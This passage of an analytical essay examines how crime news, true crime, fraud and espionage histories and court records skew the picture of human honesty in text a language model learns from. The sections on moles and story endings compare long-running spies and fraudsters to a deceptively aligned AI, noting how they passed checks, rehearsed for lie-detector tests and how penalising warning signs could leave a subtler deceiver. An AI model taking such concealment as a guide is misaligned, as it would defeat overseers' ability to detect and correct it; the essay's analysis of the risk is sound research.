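| Murder | 23 / 26 | 14 / 1 | 12 / 11 |
| Robbery | 4 / 398 | 5 / 38 | 8 / 317 |
| Burglary | 2 / 980 | 2 / 145 | 0 / 1,120 |
| Theft | 3 / 1,432 | 3 / 1,082 | 5 / 2,178 |
| Vehicle theft | 3 / 991 | 0 / 66 | 0 / 417 |

Per crime, Detroit's murders produced about 430 times as many stories as its burglaries. This comparison is rough, because it relies on monthly figures that spread crime evenly over the year and because some stories concern crimes from earlier months, but correcting for these problems would not close a gap of several hundredfold. Total coverage did not follow the amount of crime either. Detroit had the highest crime rate of any large American city in the ranking that Dailey and Wenger used, and El Paso had the lowest, yet the El Paso paper printed 97 crime stories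 to Detroit's 82. Dailey and Wenger suggest that editors may stop treating crime as news where it is common.

True crime is even more selective. Wyant and Steinberg coded all 257 free episodes released between February 2020 and May 2021 by the three episodic true-crime podcasts that consistently ranked among the most downloaded in the United States, *My Favorite Murder*, *Morbid* and *Crime Junkie*. The episodes covered 294 cases, including 68 in which there was no crime or no way to tell whether there had been one. Of the other 226, 199 (88 per cent) were homicides. Homicides also made up almost 80 per cent of the crimes in true-crime books, according to a 1995 content analysis by Alexis Durham and colleagues quoted in *Crime Control of True Crime*.

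The podcasts also chose unusual homicides. Women were 76 per cent of the victims, compared with 20 per cent in the FBI's figures for 2020, and white people were 88 per cent, compared with 40 per cent. Guns were the weapon in 27 per cent of the podcast cases with a single known weapon, compared with 77 per cent in the FBI's figures. Only the proportion of male killers was similar, at 84 per cent in the podcasts and 88 per cent in the FBI's figures. Some of the differences may reflect changes over time, because the podcasts covered cases from many decades.

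### Much crime involves no deceit

Not all true crime and crime news is about deceivers. Robbers do not usually pretend to be anything else, and neither does a man who punches someone outside a bar. A killer who denies everything to the police has lied, but that doesn't make the killer two-faced, since there may have been no friendly front before the crime.

Fraud, the crime that depends on deceit, accounted for about 4.1 million of the 9.6 million incidents in the main crime survey for England and Wales in 2024, compared with 2.9 million thefts, Neighbourhood Watch reports. Violence is much rarer. *Lawless Britain* (Nelson, 2026) gives the survey's estimate for the year to June 2026 as 939,000 incidents, out of a total that the Office for National Statistics puts at 9.7 million. If true-crime authors chose cases in proportion to these figures, more than two-fifths of their work would be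 about fraud. But the podcasts were overwhelmingly about homicide, and Wyant and Steinberg's examples of the other 27 crimes are kidnappings, hijackings, assaults, robberies and riots. The selection that makes true crime unrepresentative therefore also steers it away from the most common crime of deceit.

Even fraud may not involve a liar whom a writer could portray. The typical victim finds an unfamiliar payment on a bank statement and never learns who made it. The Office for National Statistics found that the victim had no contact with the offender in 79 per cent of fraud incidents in the year to March 2025, and in 90 per cent of bank and credit account fraud incidents.

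Newspapers are harder to generalise about. MediaSmarts' *Crime news norms and practices* states that violent crime gets more attention even when it is falling, while fraud gets far less even when it is rising. But in Sydney's two main daily newspapers in 2013, 34 per cent of 935 sampled articles on six types of crime were about fraud, more than were about assault or drugs. The six types did not include murder or sexual assault, and well over a third of the fraud articles came from a single series of corruption hearings involving politicians. The FBI comparison doesn't help here because its list of crimes leaves out fraud. The amount of deceit in crime news probably depends on whether there is a big scandal to cover that year.

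The podcasts also cover a disproportionate number of killings by strangers, which reduces the number of deceivers because a stranger has no marriage or friendship to fake. When the relationship between killer and victim was known, the killer was a stranger in 49 per cent of the podcast homicides, against 21 per cent in the official figures. But 46 of the 199 homicide cases concerned serial killers, who have to seem harmless to somebody between murders to stay free. Wyant and Steinberg coded weapons, demographics and relationships, but not whether anyone in a case deceived anyone else, so their figures do not give the proportion of deceivers.

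### Who lies in *In Cold Blood*

Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood* (1966) shows how the honest and dishonest people in a true crime book compare. It tells how two men on parole, Richard Hickock and Perry Smith, killed the Kansas farmer Herbert Clutter, his wife and two of their children in November 1959. The two men had come to rob a safe that did not exist.

| Person | Conduct in the story |
|---|---|
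| Hickock | Tells his parents he is off to visit Smith's sister, charms shopkeepers into taking bad cheques, and denies the murders until detectives break his story |
| Smith | Backs up the alibi, then confesses, then changes his account of who killed whom |
| Floyd Wells, Hickock's former cellmate | Sincerely but wrongly tells Hickock that Clutter has a safe, and later tells the authorities about Hickock's plan |
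| Hickock's parents | Truthful, but repeat the false alibi because they believe it |
| Bobby Rupp, boyfriend of the Clutters' daughter | Truthful, though the police suspect him at first |
| The detectives | Mostly truthful, but one lets Hickock's parents think he has come only about the cheques and the broken parole |
| The Clutters and their neighbours | Truthful |
| Capote, as narrator | Presented the book as entirely factual, but invented its closing scene in a cemetery |

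Most of the people in Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood* are honest. An insurance company even pays out on a policy that Clutter signed on the last afternoon of his life, although the agent had not yet banked the cheque for the first premium. But readers spend far more time with the killers than with the insurance agent, and they see what the killers do in private. The day after the murders, Hickock eats with his family and falls asleep in front of a televised basketball game, and readers already know that he was at the Clutters' house the night before.

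The other characters are hard to fit into a simple count. Hickock's parents say something false but believe it. The detective misleads them to catch a murderer, and few readers would call him a villain for it. Smith kills without having pretended to be the Clutters' friend. On a strict definition, Hickock is the book's only two-faced character, and he keeps up the pretence with his family for only a few weeks. A long book about two murderers can therefore contain much less sustained deceit than a short book about an embezzler.

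### What crime coverage does to readers

Researchers have studied how selective coverage affects people for half a century. In 1976, George Gerbner and Larry Gross proposed that television gradually shapes viewers' picture of the world, an idea now called cultivation theory. If they are right, people who watch a lot of crime on television should think the world is more dangerous than it is. Critics cited by Wyant and Steinberg object that the theory never made clear how television's message causes fear, and that it paid too little attention to differences between viewers.

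The evidence on true crime is mixed. Holzemer (2024) surveyed 1,000 people in Germany and found that true-crime podcast listeners reported more fear of crime than non-listeners. Another survey, of 114 people, found no significant link between how often they listened and how common they thought crime was. One-off surveys also can't show whether true crime causes fear, since anxious people may be drawn to the genre.

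Fear of crime is not the same as expecting people to lie. Martuza, Thorbjørnsen and Sjåstad (2024), in *People Overestimate the Dishonesty of Others*, studied that expectation directly. A fuller account of the research, *Beliefs versus Reality*, pools 31 comparisons from 11 experiments. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie*, describes the usual procedure. Participants silently picked a number, watched a die roll and reported whether they had guessed right. They earned a small bonus if they said they had, and nobody could check whether it was true.

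The experimenters could still work out how many people cheated, without exposing any individual, by comparing the number of claimed matches with the number expected by chance. With an ordinary die, one person in six should guess correctly. If 30 per cent of people would claim a match whatever the die showed, about 42 per cent would claim one in total, because one in six of the honest 70 per cent would also guess right.

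About 30 per cent of participants cheated across the experiments. When asked what share of others would cheat, participants overestimated by an average of 13.6 percentage points. Nearly two-thirds guessed at least five points too high, and about a quarter guessed too low. In a separate study, 285 managers expected 55 per cent of people to cheat at the die game. The participants were all Americans recruited online, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

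This is consistent with Levine's truth-default theory, on which people normally believe what others tell them. Someone can believe a colleague's account of the weekend and still be cynical about people in general, for example when guessing what several hundred strangers will do for money if nobody is looking.

Martuza and colleagues have not established where that cynicism comes from. The news is one possible source. *Manufacturing Pessimism* describes how newsrooms and social-media algorithms favour the negative, and *Beliefs versus Reality* would fit that explanation. Dolan also mentions the possibility that bad events stick in the memory, which could happen to someone who never read the news. Participants might also have been tempted by the bonus themselves and assumed that others would give in, since the overestimate was larger when real money was at stake than in imaginary shopping scenarios.

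This pessimism was easy to reduce. In a study of 981 adults, the researchers told some participants that 70 per cent of people behave honestly in these tests and that most people expect worse. Those participants then reported more trust in people generally and less cynicism than participants who had read only a general description of the research. The researchers did not measure how long the change lasted, and the good news may simply have put participants in a better mood.

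### Where the comparison with a model breaks down

Dailey and Wenger point out that most people have little or no first-hand experience of crime, so they learn about it from the media. In this respect they resemble a language model, but they also have a great deal of first-hand experience of honesty. Someone who listens to a murder podcast on the way to work then spends the day among colleagues who fill in their timesheets correctly, and buys lunch from a person who gives the right change. A pretrained model has no such experience to weigh against what it has read. This is a reason to expect selective coverage to distort a model's picture of people more than a reader's.

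Crime writing may also distort a language model's picture less than a true-crime fan's. The training corpus contains far more repair forums and recipes than any fan would read, although how much they dilute the crime writing depends on the share of each. The model's task is also to predict text, so it is right to expect a murder in the next transcript of *My Favorite Murder*. That expectation is accurate, unlike a listener's conclusion that strangers commit half of all murders.

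For an assistant, it matters whether the expectation of lying stays within the genre. A model could learn from podcasts how killers talk to detectives without becoming suspicious of people who ask ordinary questions, such as how to fix a dripping tap. Clear signs of genre, such as a host's greeting or a chapter heading, make this easier. It is harder when a sentence could come from anywhere. "The husband told police that he had been asleep" might open a truthful account in a short report of a gas leak, or a lie in a retelling of a famous murder. If the training data contains enough retellings of the murder, a model trained to predict the next line has good reason to doubt him.

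## Fraud reporting and espionage history know only the exposed

Writers cannot describe a fraud or an act of espionage as a deception until somebody discovers it. A murder usually leaves a body, so people can write about it even if nobody ever identifies the killer, but a well-run fraud leaves accounts that balance, and a careful spy puts the documents back in the right drawer. This dependence on discovery is called exposure selection, and it distorts the written record in two opposite directions.

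In an invented county, 15 of the 1,000 charity treasurers steal, and auditors catch five of them. The local paper reports those five thefts and profiles five honest treasurers, so half the treasurers in the paper are thieves, compared with 1.5 per cent in the county. But all the treasurers, including the ten uncaught thieves, also write annual reports for the members. The thieves' reports thank the volunteers and explain the cost of the new roof, just as the honest ones do. A model trained on all this text would get too many examples of thieves from the newspaper, and it would also treat ten thieves as honest.

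These errors do not cancel out, because the newspaper shapes what a model learns about treasurers other people describe, while the annual reports shape what it learns about how an honest treasurer writes. The size of the second error depends on how many deceivers go uncaught, which sounds impossible to count.

### Estimating the frauds that nobody found

The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave economists a way to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. In 2001 Andersen audited about a fifth of America's large listed companies, including the energy company Enron, whose accounting scandal broke that October and brought down both firms. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to check their books for similar fraud. Journalists were looking too, as were short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

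Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets over $750 million. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003, so it had begun before anyone knew that the extra scrutiny was coming.

The share of companies that get caught equals the share that cheat multiplied by a cheat's chance of being caught. Dyck and colleagues assumed that Andersen's clients had cheated about as often as other companies. They also assumed that the scrutiny after Enron exposed all the cheating at those clients, so that a cheat's chance of being caught there was 1. The unknown share of cheats then drops out, which leaves two quantities that anyone can observe:

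chance of detection in normal times = share caught among other companies ÷ share caught among former Andersen clients

Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, show how this works. There were 168, excluding clerical errors. The published ratio implies that about 51 came from former Andersen clients (14.4 per cent of that group) and about 117 from the other companies (4.9 per cent). Dividing the second percentage by the first gives 0.34. The other measures of misconduct gave ratios between 0.29 and 0.52.

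| Measure of misconduct | Cases | Estimated chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed through auditors | 21 | 0.29 |
| Restatements | 168 | 0.34 |
| Shareholder suits alleging securities fraud | 63 | 0.47 |
| Enforcement notices from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 59 | 0.52 |

Dyck and colleagues trust the first two measures most, because a new auditor is well placed to find false accounts but may never hear about, say, price-fixing. Combining those two measures gives a detection rate of 33 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 24 to 45 per cent.

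Eight measures of actual or likely misconduct from 1998 to 2000 showed no sign that Andersen's clients were unusually dishonest, which is the obvious objection to the estimate. When Dyck and colleagues again compared Andersen's former clients with other firms for 2004 to 2006, after the alarm had faded, the two groups no longer differed significantly. The estimate also assumes that scrutiny exposed everything. It almost certainly didn't, which would make the true detection rate lower than a third. The rate would also be lower if the Enron scandal made auditors more careful with everyone. One-third is therefore better read as an upper limit, though an imprecise one, since the auditor measure rests on only 21 cases.

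In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing alleged securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that share by the detection rate gives an estimate that 10 per cent were committing such fraud, detected or not, with an interval of 7 to 14 per cent. The same calculation for restatements suggests that 41 per cent of companies misreported their finances in an average year.

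"Fraud" may be too strong a word for some of these cases. Proving it requires showing intent, and because the companies settled, no court ever decided whether they had meant to deceive. Three executives can also commit fraud at a company whose 20,000 other employees know nothing about it. Still, if the estimates are roughly right, in any given year six or seven large companies in every hundred were committing securities fraud that nobody would uncover. They published annual reports like other companies, and the public record gives a model no reason to read those reports differently.

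### From discovery to publication

Fraud against employers is a more personal kind of deceit, because the culprit usually has to fool colleagues and a boss. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for investigators, surveys its members about such cases every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. The median was 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees, 23 for those by owners and executives, and 24 for those involving false financial statements.

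A third of the frauds in the survey ended within six months, while 5 per cent continued for more than five years. The longest frauds matter disproportionately because someone who deceives an employer for six years writes far more outwardly normal emails than someone who does so for six weeks. They account for about 18 per cent of all the months of fraud, if we count each of them as only five years and use the midpoint of the duration band for the rest.

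These durations cover only frauds that ended. A scheme that began in 2010 and is still running does not appear in the survey, and the schemes that last longest are the most likely to be missing. The typical fraud therefore probably lasts longer than a year, though nobody can say by how much. The investigators also chose which cases to submit, so the sample is not random.

Most of the fraudsters produced false text. Investigators found forged physical documents in 39 per cent of cases and altered ones in 33 per cent, and only 11 per cent of cases involved no concealment. A forged invoice must look like a real one to succeed, so a model trained on it with no explanation that it is forged learns what genuine invoices look like.

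Even after an employer discovers a fraud, the public may never hear of it. Victims alerted the media in only 1 per cent of cases and referred 54 per cent to law enforcement. Of the victims that did not go to the authorities, 35 per cent gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. Reporters can also learn of a case from a court or a disgruntled colleague, so 1 per cent is not the share that reached print. But if the one-in-three detection rate for large companies also applied to fraud by employees, fewer than one fraud in five would reach the police.

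Journalists play a larger part when the company is big. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* and found that employees, the media and industry regulators mattered more in exposing them than investors, auditors or the SEC. Published fraud stories favour large companies because readers care more about them and more people with a reason to talk or write are watching. A shop manager who has been skimming the till since 2015 attracts less interest and has fewer such people watching.

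### Half a million emails from Enron

The writing of undiscovered fraudsters is difficult to study because nobody knows which writing is theirs. The emails of Enron employees are the nearest substitute, since they predate the company's exposure and are now public. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees America's wholesale energy markets, obtained and released the mailboxes of about 150 employees. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009) describes how a version of this archive became a test for software that helps lawyers search for evidence. After duplicates were removed, that version held 569,034 messages from 1998 to 2002, with 278,757 attachments.

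For the test, they drafted an imaginary securities-fraud complaint and seven requests for documents. Several concerned matters close to the real scandal. One was for everything about "prepay" transactions, in which a buyer pays in advance for a commodity such as gas. Enron used these transactions to disguise borrowing. Others covered the destruction of documents, the company's financial forecasts and its dealings with stock analysts. But one was for routine schedules and bids for supplying energy, and another was for everything about fantasy football, a game in which people pick imaginary teams of real players.

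Lawyers judged whether messages were relevant to these requests, not whether they were honest, so the exercise does not give a rate of deceit. It does suggest why the rate is probably low. A message about shredding could be a reminder of the company's normal policy or an order to keep everything. A message about a prepay deal could come from a clerk who takes the deal at face value and wants to know the delivery date. Even a hypothetical 5,000 knowingly deceptive messages would be less than 1 per cent of the archive. The deceit at Enron lay mainly in what a few people knew about the purpose of certain deals, and they had little need to mention that purpose in routine emails.

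This partly supports the case for sincerity. If most of the messages sent inside one of the most famous frauds in history are sincere, then most everyday text is written by people who mean what they say. However, counting messages hides two-faced people, just as counting lies does. If an executive sends 50 honest emails a day and signs one misleading statement a quarter, a model trained only on the emails would learn to portray the executive as busy, courteous and apparently sincere.

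A model can compare Enron's emails with books and news reports that name the people responsible, but it has no such accounts to compare with the emails of a fraudster who was never caught. The Enron archive is also a product of exposure selection, because it became public only after the company failed. An honest energy company has little reason to publish half a million internal messages, so a researcher who wants to study real corporate email is likely to start with Enron's.

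### A few hundred spies and several million clearances

Historians of espionage can count the known spies, but they have no event like the collapse of an accounting firm from which to estimate the number of undetected ones. The American defence department set up a research centre on the subject, PERSEREC, after the arrest in 1985 of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for about 20 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the centre, examines 209 Americans who spied or tried to. It includes people who defected, died before trial or received immunity, if published sources contained clear evidence against them. It also includes some leakers and people who broke export-control laws.

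| How long they spied | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught before passing anything on | 6 | 29 | 19 |
| Less than a year | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| One year to just under five | 23 | 16 | 22 |
| Five years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 |

Sixty-two of the 209 had no security clearance, the official permission to see classified information, when they began. Many of them worked with an accomplice who had one. Herbig could not establish the status of nine others, which leaves 138 known spies with clearances over nearly seven decades.

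ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, reports that 4,243,937 people were eligible for access to classified information on 1 October 2019, and 2,949,756 of them had it. The trade news site ClearanceJobs puts the number eligible at about 5.5 million by early fiscal year 2026, although only 2.2 to 2.4 million had access in recent years.

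Dividing all 138 spies by the number of people eligible in 2019 gives about one in 31,000. That overstates the rate, because many millions more must have held clearances at some point since 1947. In the latest group, 37 people known to have had clearances began spying between 1990 and 2015, or about 1.4 a year. If the number eligible had been the same every year as in 2019, about one in three million eligible people would have started spying each year and later been found out.

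The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, arrived at a similarly small figure for a different population. It put the annual chance that a foreign-born person in the United States would commit an espionage-related crime and be discovered at about 1 in 2.2 million. Every count of spies is limited to those who were discovered. Herbig accepts that there are undoubtedly more cases that the authorities have not made public, and others they have not uncovered.

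Loyal officers far outnumber disloyal ones on almost any assumption about how many spies were never caught, though spy books give the opposite impression. If the authorities had caught only one spy in a hundred, there would have been 13,800 spies with clearances, still only about one for every 300 people eligible for a clearance in 2019.

Governments also retell the same cases. PERSEREC's *Espionage and Other Compromises of National Security 1975-2008* (2009) is a collection of case summaries that the American government has published in successive editions since 1985. The 2009 edition added 20 cases and expanded old ones. Security trainers use the cases in briefings and newsletters, and each copy that reaches the web adds another account of an exposed spy to the corpus.

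Exposure selection may also explain part of the decline in long espionage careers that Herbig calls heartening for counter-espionage. Thirty-seven per cent of the spies who began before 1980 lasted at least five years, compared with 26 per cent of those who began in the 1980s and 18 per cent of those who began later. But a study that ended in 2015 could not include someone who started in 2005 and will go undetected until 2035, so the percentage could fall even if spies were not being caught any sooner. Marta Velazquez, a lawyer who worked for several American government agencies, became a Cuban agent in 1983, and the public learned of it only in 2013.

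### Moles and long frauds

Most liars are poor models for a two-faced AI system. Even Richard Hickock, one of the killers in *In Cold Blood*, deceived his family for only a few weeks. A mole, a spy inside the organisation they betray, fits the definition much better, as does someone who runs a fraud for decades. Such people appear cooperative under supervision, and often do the job they are paid for, while serving an aim that would end their careers if discovered.

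| Person | Front | Hidden aim | Time | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Philby | British intelligence officer who once ran the section working against Soviet spies | To serve the Soviet Union | Nearly 30 years | An old acquaintance came forward with evidence, and he fled to Moscow in 1963 |
| Aldrich Ames | CIA counter-intelligence officer | To earn money from Moscow | Nearly 9 years | Investigators traced his unexplained wealth and the FBI arrested him in 1994 |
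| Ana Montes | Leading Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency | To help Cuba | About 17 years | The FBI arrested her soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers | State Department analyst and his wife, who worked at a bank | To help Cuba | About 30 years | An FBI agent posed as a Cuban contact, and they confided in him |
| Bernard Madoff | Respected stockbroker and fund manager | To hide that client money was not being invested | At least 15 years | Clients asked for more money than he had in 2008, and he confessed |

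The Myers case shows how detailed such accounts are. Cuban intelligence recruited the couple and told Kendall to look for a job in Washington that would give him access to secrets. He did well enough at the State Department to become a European analyst with a top-secret clearance. According to Herbig, he memorised information at work or took notes, and if he brought a document home he returned it the next morning. Gwendolyn typed up the material and sometimes passed it on by exchanging shopping trolleys with a Cuban agent in a supermarket.

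A few pages like these give a model most of what it needs to represent a two-faced character. They also describe someone who performed well in order to reach a position of trust, which is close to what safety researchers fear from a deceptively aligned system. A corpus also contains factual accounts of people rehearsing for an evaluation. When Velazquez and Montes travelled secretly to Cuba for training in 1985, for example, their instructors gave them practice lie-detector tests.

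A liar does not need an impressive reputation to go undetected. Montes became the most senior Cuba analyst in her agency, and the financial world admired Madoff, but Ames was a mediocre officer with a drinking problem. He passed two lie-detector tests while spying for Moscow. The SEC looked into Madoff's business several times without finding the fraud. Such cases give a model examples of overseers checking a liar and concluding that nothing was wrong.

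The comparison between moles and AI assistants is limited because moles had lives and loyalties outside the job, and the spies among them had foreign governments to instruct or pay them. Not everyone in Herbig's study was a mole, either. Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old defence contractor, gave secrets to a 27-year-old woman he was having an affair with. John Reece Roth, a physics professor, used foreign graduate students on restricted military research despite warnings that this was illegal. Of the 209 people in the study, 54 failed to pass anything on, and only 56 spied for five years or more.

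Fifty-six people over seven decades is very few, so moles would hardly affect a model's idea of human character if that idea depended on how common each kind of person is in life. But writers have retold Philby's story for more than half a century, and each retelling pairs his outwardly loyal conduct with an explanation of what he was really doing. A loyal colleague of his may appear in the corpus only as a name in an index.

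### What the endings teach

Every deceiver in the table was arrested, fled or confessed. On the reassuring interpretation, a model that reads thousands of such stories learns that deception fails because someone notices a discrepancy, and that the deceiver then loses everything. Many of the stories also include an honest person who speaks up. In ACFE's survey, tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from employees. When such a model writes about a two-faced character, it should tend to have the character found out. An assistant that had learned the same expectation might treat concealment as a bad plan.

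Suppose two countries have 100 embezzlers each, and the police catch 90 in one and 10 in the other. Every book about an embezzler in either country will end in discovery, because nobody can write about the ones who were never discovered. Readers therefore can't tell from the endings how likely a deceiver is to get caught. A naive reader would conclude that almost all deceivers are caught, but a careful one would notice that the undiscovered cases are missing and might reach the worrying conclusion that deceit often works.

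A careful reader can learn from accounts of long deceptions that discovery can take decades and may depend on somebody else's mistake. The FBI learned about Velazquez from Montes, who talked after her own arrest, and by the time prosecutors made the charges public, Velazquez was living in Sweden, safe from extradition. Histories of espionage also describe in detail how each spy got caught, so somebody who wanted to avoid discovery could read them as lists of errors, such as spending unexplained money or trusting a stranger who claims to come from Havana.

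It is unclear which kind of reader a language model resembles. Models do not always use what they have learned, so a model might answer, when asked, that many frauds go undetected and still have the embezzler caught in every story it writes.

The discovery also comes near the end of the story, and most of the text before it describes a deception that is working. In the middle of a book about Philby, the next passage usually shows his colleagues still trusting him. If a fraud had the same chance of discovery every day, a median duration of 12 months would mean a daily chance of about 0.2 per cent. An assistant answering a user is in the middle of its story, so even a model that predicts that all deceivers eventually fail has little basis for predicting failure today.

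These stories could also mislead a model in a way that may favour honesty. Their writers know how events turned out, so they pick out the signs that everyone missed at the time. Investigators in ACFE's survey reported that 84 per cent of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, but they already knew who was guilty, and the figure does not measure how many honest employees behaved the same way. A model trained on such accounts may learn to picture a deceiver who shows warning signs, unlike the undiscovered thief whose annual report looks like everyone else's. If the two-faced assistant it can imagine also shows such signs, that assistant no longer behaves identically to a sincere one, and post-training has something to penalise. But a developer who penalised the signs without removing the hidden aim would be left with a deceiver more like Montes, whose agency kept promoting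 her.

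## Court records begin with a dispute

Almost every court case starts when somebody accuses somebody else of doing wrong, but the accusation need not involve deceit. A landlord and a tenant can both be honest and still disagree about who pays for the boiler. Court records are therefore not necessarily about liars in the way that spy books and fraud reporting are. How much a model learns about liars from them depends on which disputes reach a court, which of those disputes leave a document, and what the documents are about.

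### What a case leaves on paper

A lawsuit produces several kinds of text. In the pleadings, the plaintiff makes accusations and the defendant admits or denies them. Transcripts record what people said in court, and judges explain their decisions in opinions. Criminal cases add an indictment or other charging document, often a plea agreement, and a presentence report, in which a probation officer describes the crime and the defendant's life. Federal courts must send these documents to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, the agency that writes the federal sentencing guidelines, but the public does not normally see presentence reports.

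Opinions are much easier to obtain. Harvard's law library scanned about 40 million pages of American court decisions, producing a dataset of over 6.7 million cases, according to the Library Innovation Lab's *Caselaw Access Project*. The last restrictions on its use expired in March 2024 (Library Innovation Lab, *Transitions for the Caselaw Access Project*, 2024). The collection contains only decisions that courts designated for official publication and leaves out most lower-court decisions and the parties' filings and exhibits (Caselaw Access Project, *What data do we have?*). Government Technology's *Harvard Converts Millions of Legal Documents into Open Data* describes it as mainly supreme court and appellate decisions, with uneven coverage of trial courts.

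CourtListener, a free website run by the non-profit Free Law Project, includes the Harvard cases and many others. It has over 10 million opinions, according to the Free Law Project's *CourtListener Research and Awareness Website*. The organisation estimates that the site holds more than 99.9 per cent of published American precedents, the decisions that guide later courts.

The federal courts charge for most filings through an online system called PACER, but opinions and orders are free. The Free Law Project (2017) collected about 3.4 million of these opinions and orders from some 1.5 million trial-court and bankruptcy cases. Complaints and transcripts usually reach its archive only after somebody buys them. About 30,000 people use a browser extension that sends the archive a copy of whatever they buy. Many are journalists, so the Free Law Project considers the documents they contribute some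 of the most newsworthy in the country. The filings in the archive therefore lean towards scandal for the same reason that crime news does, while the opinions mostly do not.

### From grievance to opinion

Most quarrels never reach a court. In *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, Miller and Sarat surveyed American households about problems that a civil court could have handled, and studied which ones led to a claim and then to a dispute. According to the *Dispute pyramid* entry in Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, about 700 of every 1,000 grievances lead to a claim, about 100 to hiring a lawyer and about 50 to a court filing.

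Few of the cases people file reach trial. Federal trial courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, and 1,681 of them (0.4 per cent) reached trial, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Table C-4*. The share is still only 0.6 per cent without one catch-all category of personal-injury suits, which accounts for 162,125 of the closed cases. Judges dismiss many of the other cases or decide them on written arguments, so not all of them settle. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds.

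A settlement can hide deceit that someone has already discovered. A firm that settles with a cheated customer often admits nothing, and no judge writes an account of what happened.

Most criminal cases end in a guilty plea. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Table D-4* covers 82,042 federal defendants whose cases ended in the same year. Of these, 75,151 (92 per cent) pleaded guilty and 1,555 (1.9 per cent) went to trial. The courts dismissed the charges against the other 5,336. A guilty plea leaves a charging document and a judgment, but rarely a long opinion.

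Appeals produce more explanation, though much of it is brief. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Table B-12*, the twelve regional courts of appeals issued 24,318 decisions on the merits and published only 3,432 of them (14 per cent). "Unpublished" means that a decision does not set a precedent, and many such decisions are still available online. A collection limited to official volumes, such as Harvard's, omits most unpublished decisions.

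### Why close cases go to trial

In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the disputes people take to trial are not a random sample of all disputes. Their model places each dispute on a line. In a negligence case, its position shows how careless the defendant was, and a mark on the line shows how much carelessness the law allows. Both sides know where the mark is, but each can only estimate the position of the case, with some error. Each side uses its estimate to work out the chance that the plaintiff will win. They go to trial if:

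plaintiff's figure − defendant's figure > (cost of trial − cost of settling) ÷ damages

The costs are the total for both sides. Suppose $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost each side $10,000 more than settling, so the right-hand side is 0.2. The dollar amounts are invented, but the percentages below come from an illustration by Klerman and Lee.

| | Close case | Clear case |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's estimate of the chance of winning | 50% | 2.2% |
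| Defendant's estimate of the same chance | 16% | 0.1% |
| Gap | 34 points | 2.1 points |
| Least the plaintiff would accept | $40,000 | Any sum |
| Most the defendant would pay | $26,000 | $10,100 |
| Result | Trial | Settlement |

The two sides disagree equally about the defendant's carelessness in both cases. But when that carelessness is close to the threshold for liability, a small disagreement about it leads to a large disagreement about who will win.

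In this model, two honest but imprecise estimates are enough to cause a trial. The model also suggests that a case should end early when a fraudster has left a signed confession in the files, because both sides can predict the outcome. Trials would then include relatively few blatant deceptions and many cases in which it is hard to tell who is right, for example because a witness may be lying or because a clause in a lease is unclear.

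Priest and Klein's best-known prediction was that plaintiffs would win about half of trials if both sides had the same amount at stake. Nearly all studies that look for this figure fail to find it. Klerman and Lee point out that the prediction is exact only as the parties' errors shrink towards zero and trials disappear. Priest and Klein thought real courts were close to that point because they took a trial rate of 1 per cent to mean that 99 per cent of cases settled. They did not prove their results, and no one formally proved the main ones until 2016.

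Another criticism, which matters more for a study of deceit, comes from newer models that assume one side knows more than the other. A surgeon may remember a slip that the patient can only suspect. If the patient makes a take-it-or-leave-it settlement offer, surgeons who expect to lose will accept it and those who expect to win will go to trial. Defendants who know they did wrong would then tend to settle before trial.

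The evidence for this kind of selection is mixed. In a study of medical malpractice claims that Klerman and Lee describe, 10 per cent of claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23 per cent of those that did not. In thirteenth-century private prosecutions, judges for a time sent cases to juries even after the parties had settled. Juries found 82 per cent of defendants guilty in cases that had not settled and 37 per cent in cases that had. A study of New York injury cases found almost no difference between the value of settlements and the expected value of trial awards. Trials are usually a skewed sample of disputes, but nobody can assume that the skew removes liars or concentrates them.

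### What federal cases are about

Official caseload figures give a rough idea of how often deceit is the main issue. These are selected categories from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Table C-2A*, on civil suits, and *Table D-2*, on criminal defendants, for the year to September 2025.

| Category | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **All civil cases filed** | 303,563 | 100% |
| Prisoner petitions | 53,781 | 17.7% |
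| Injuries from products | 44,363 | 14.6% |
| Contract | 30,331 | 10.0% |
| Social Security | 15,641 | 5.2% |
| Fraud, including truth in lending | 2,715 | 0.9% |
| **All criminal defendants** | 79,029 | 100% |
| Immigration | 32,393 | 41.0% |
| Drugs | 15,651 | 19.8% |
| Fraud | 5,553 | 7.0% |
| False statements (part of fraud) | 325 | 0.4% |
| Obstruction of justice | 187 | 0.2% |
| Perjury | 10 | 0.01% |

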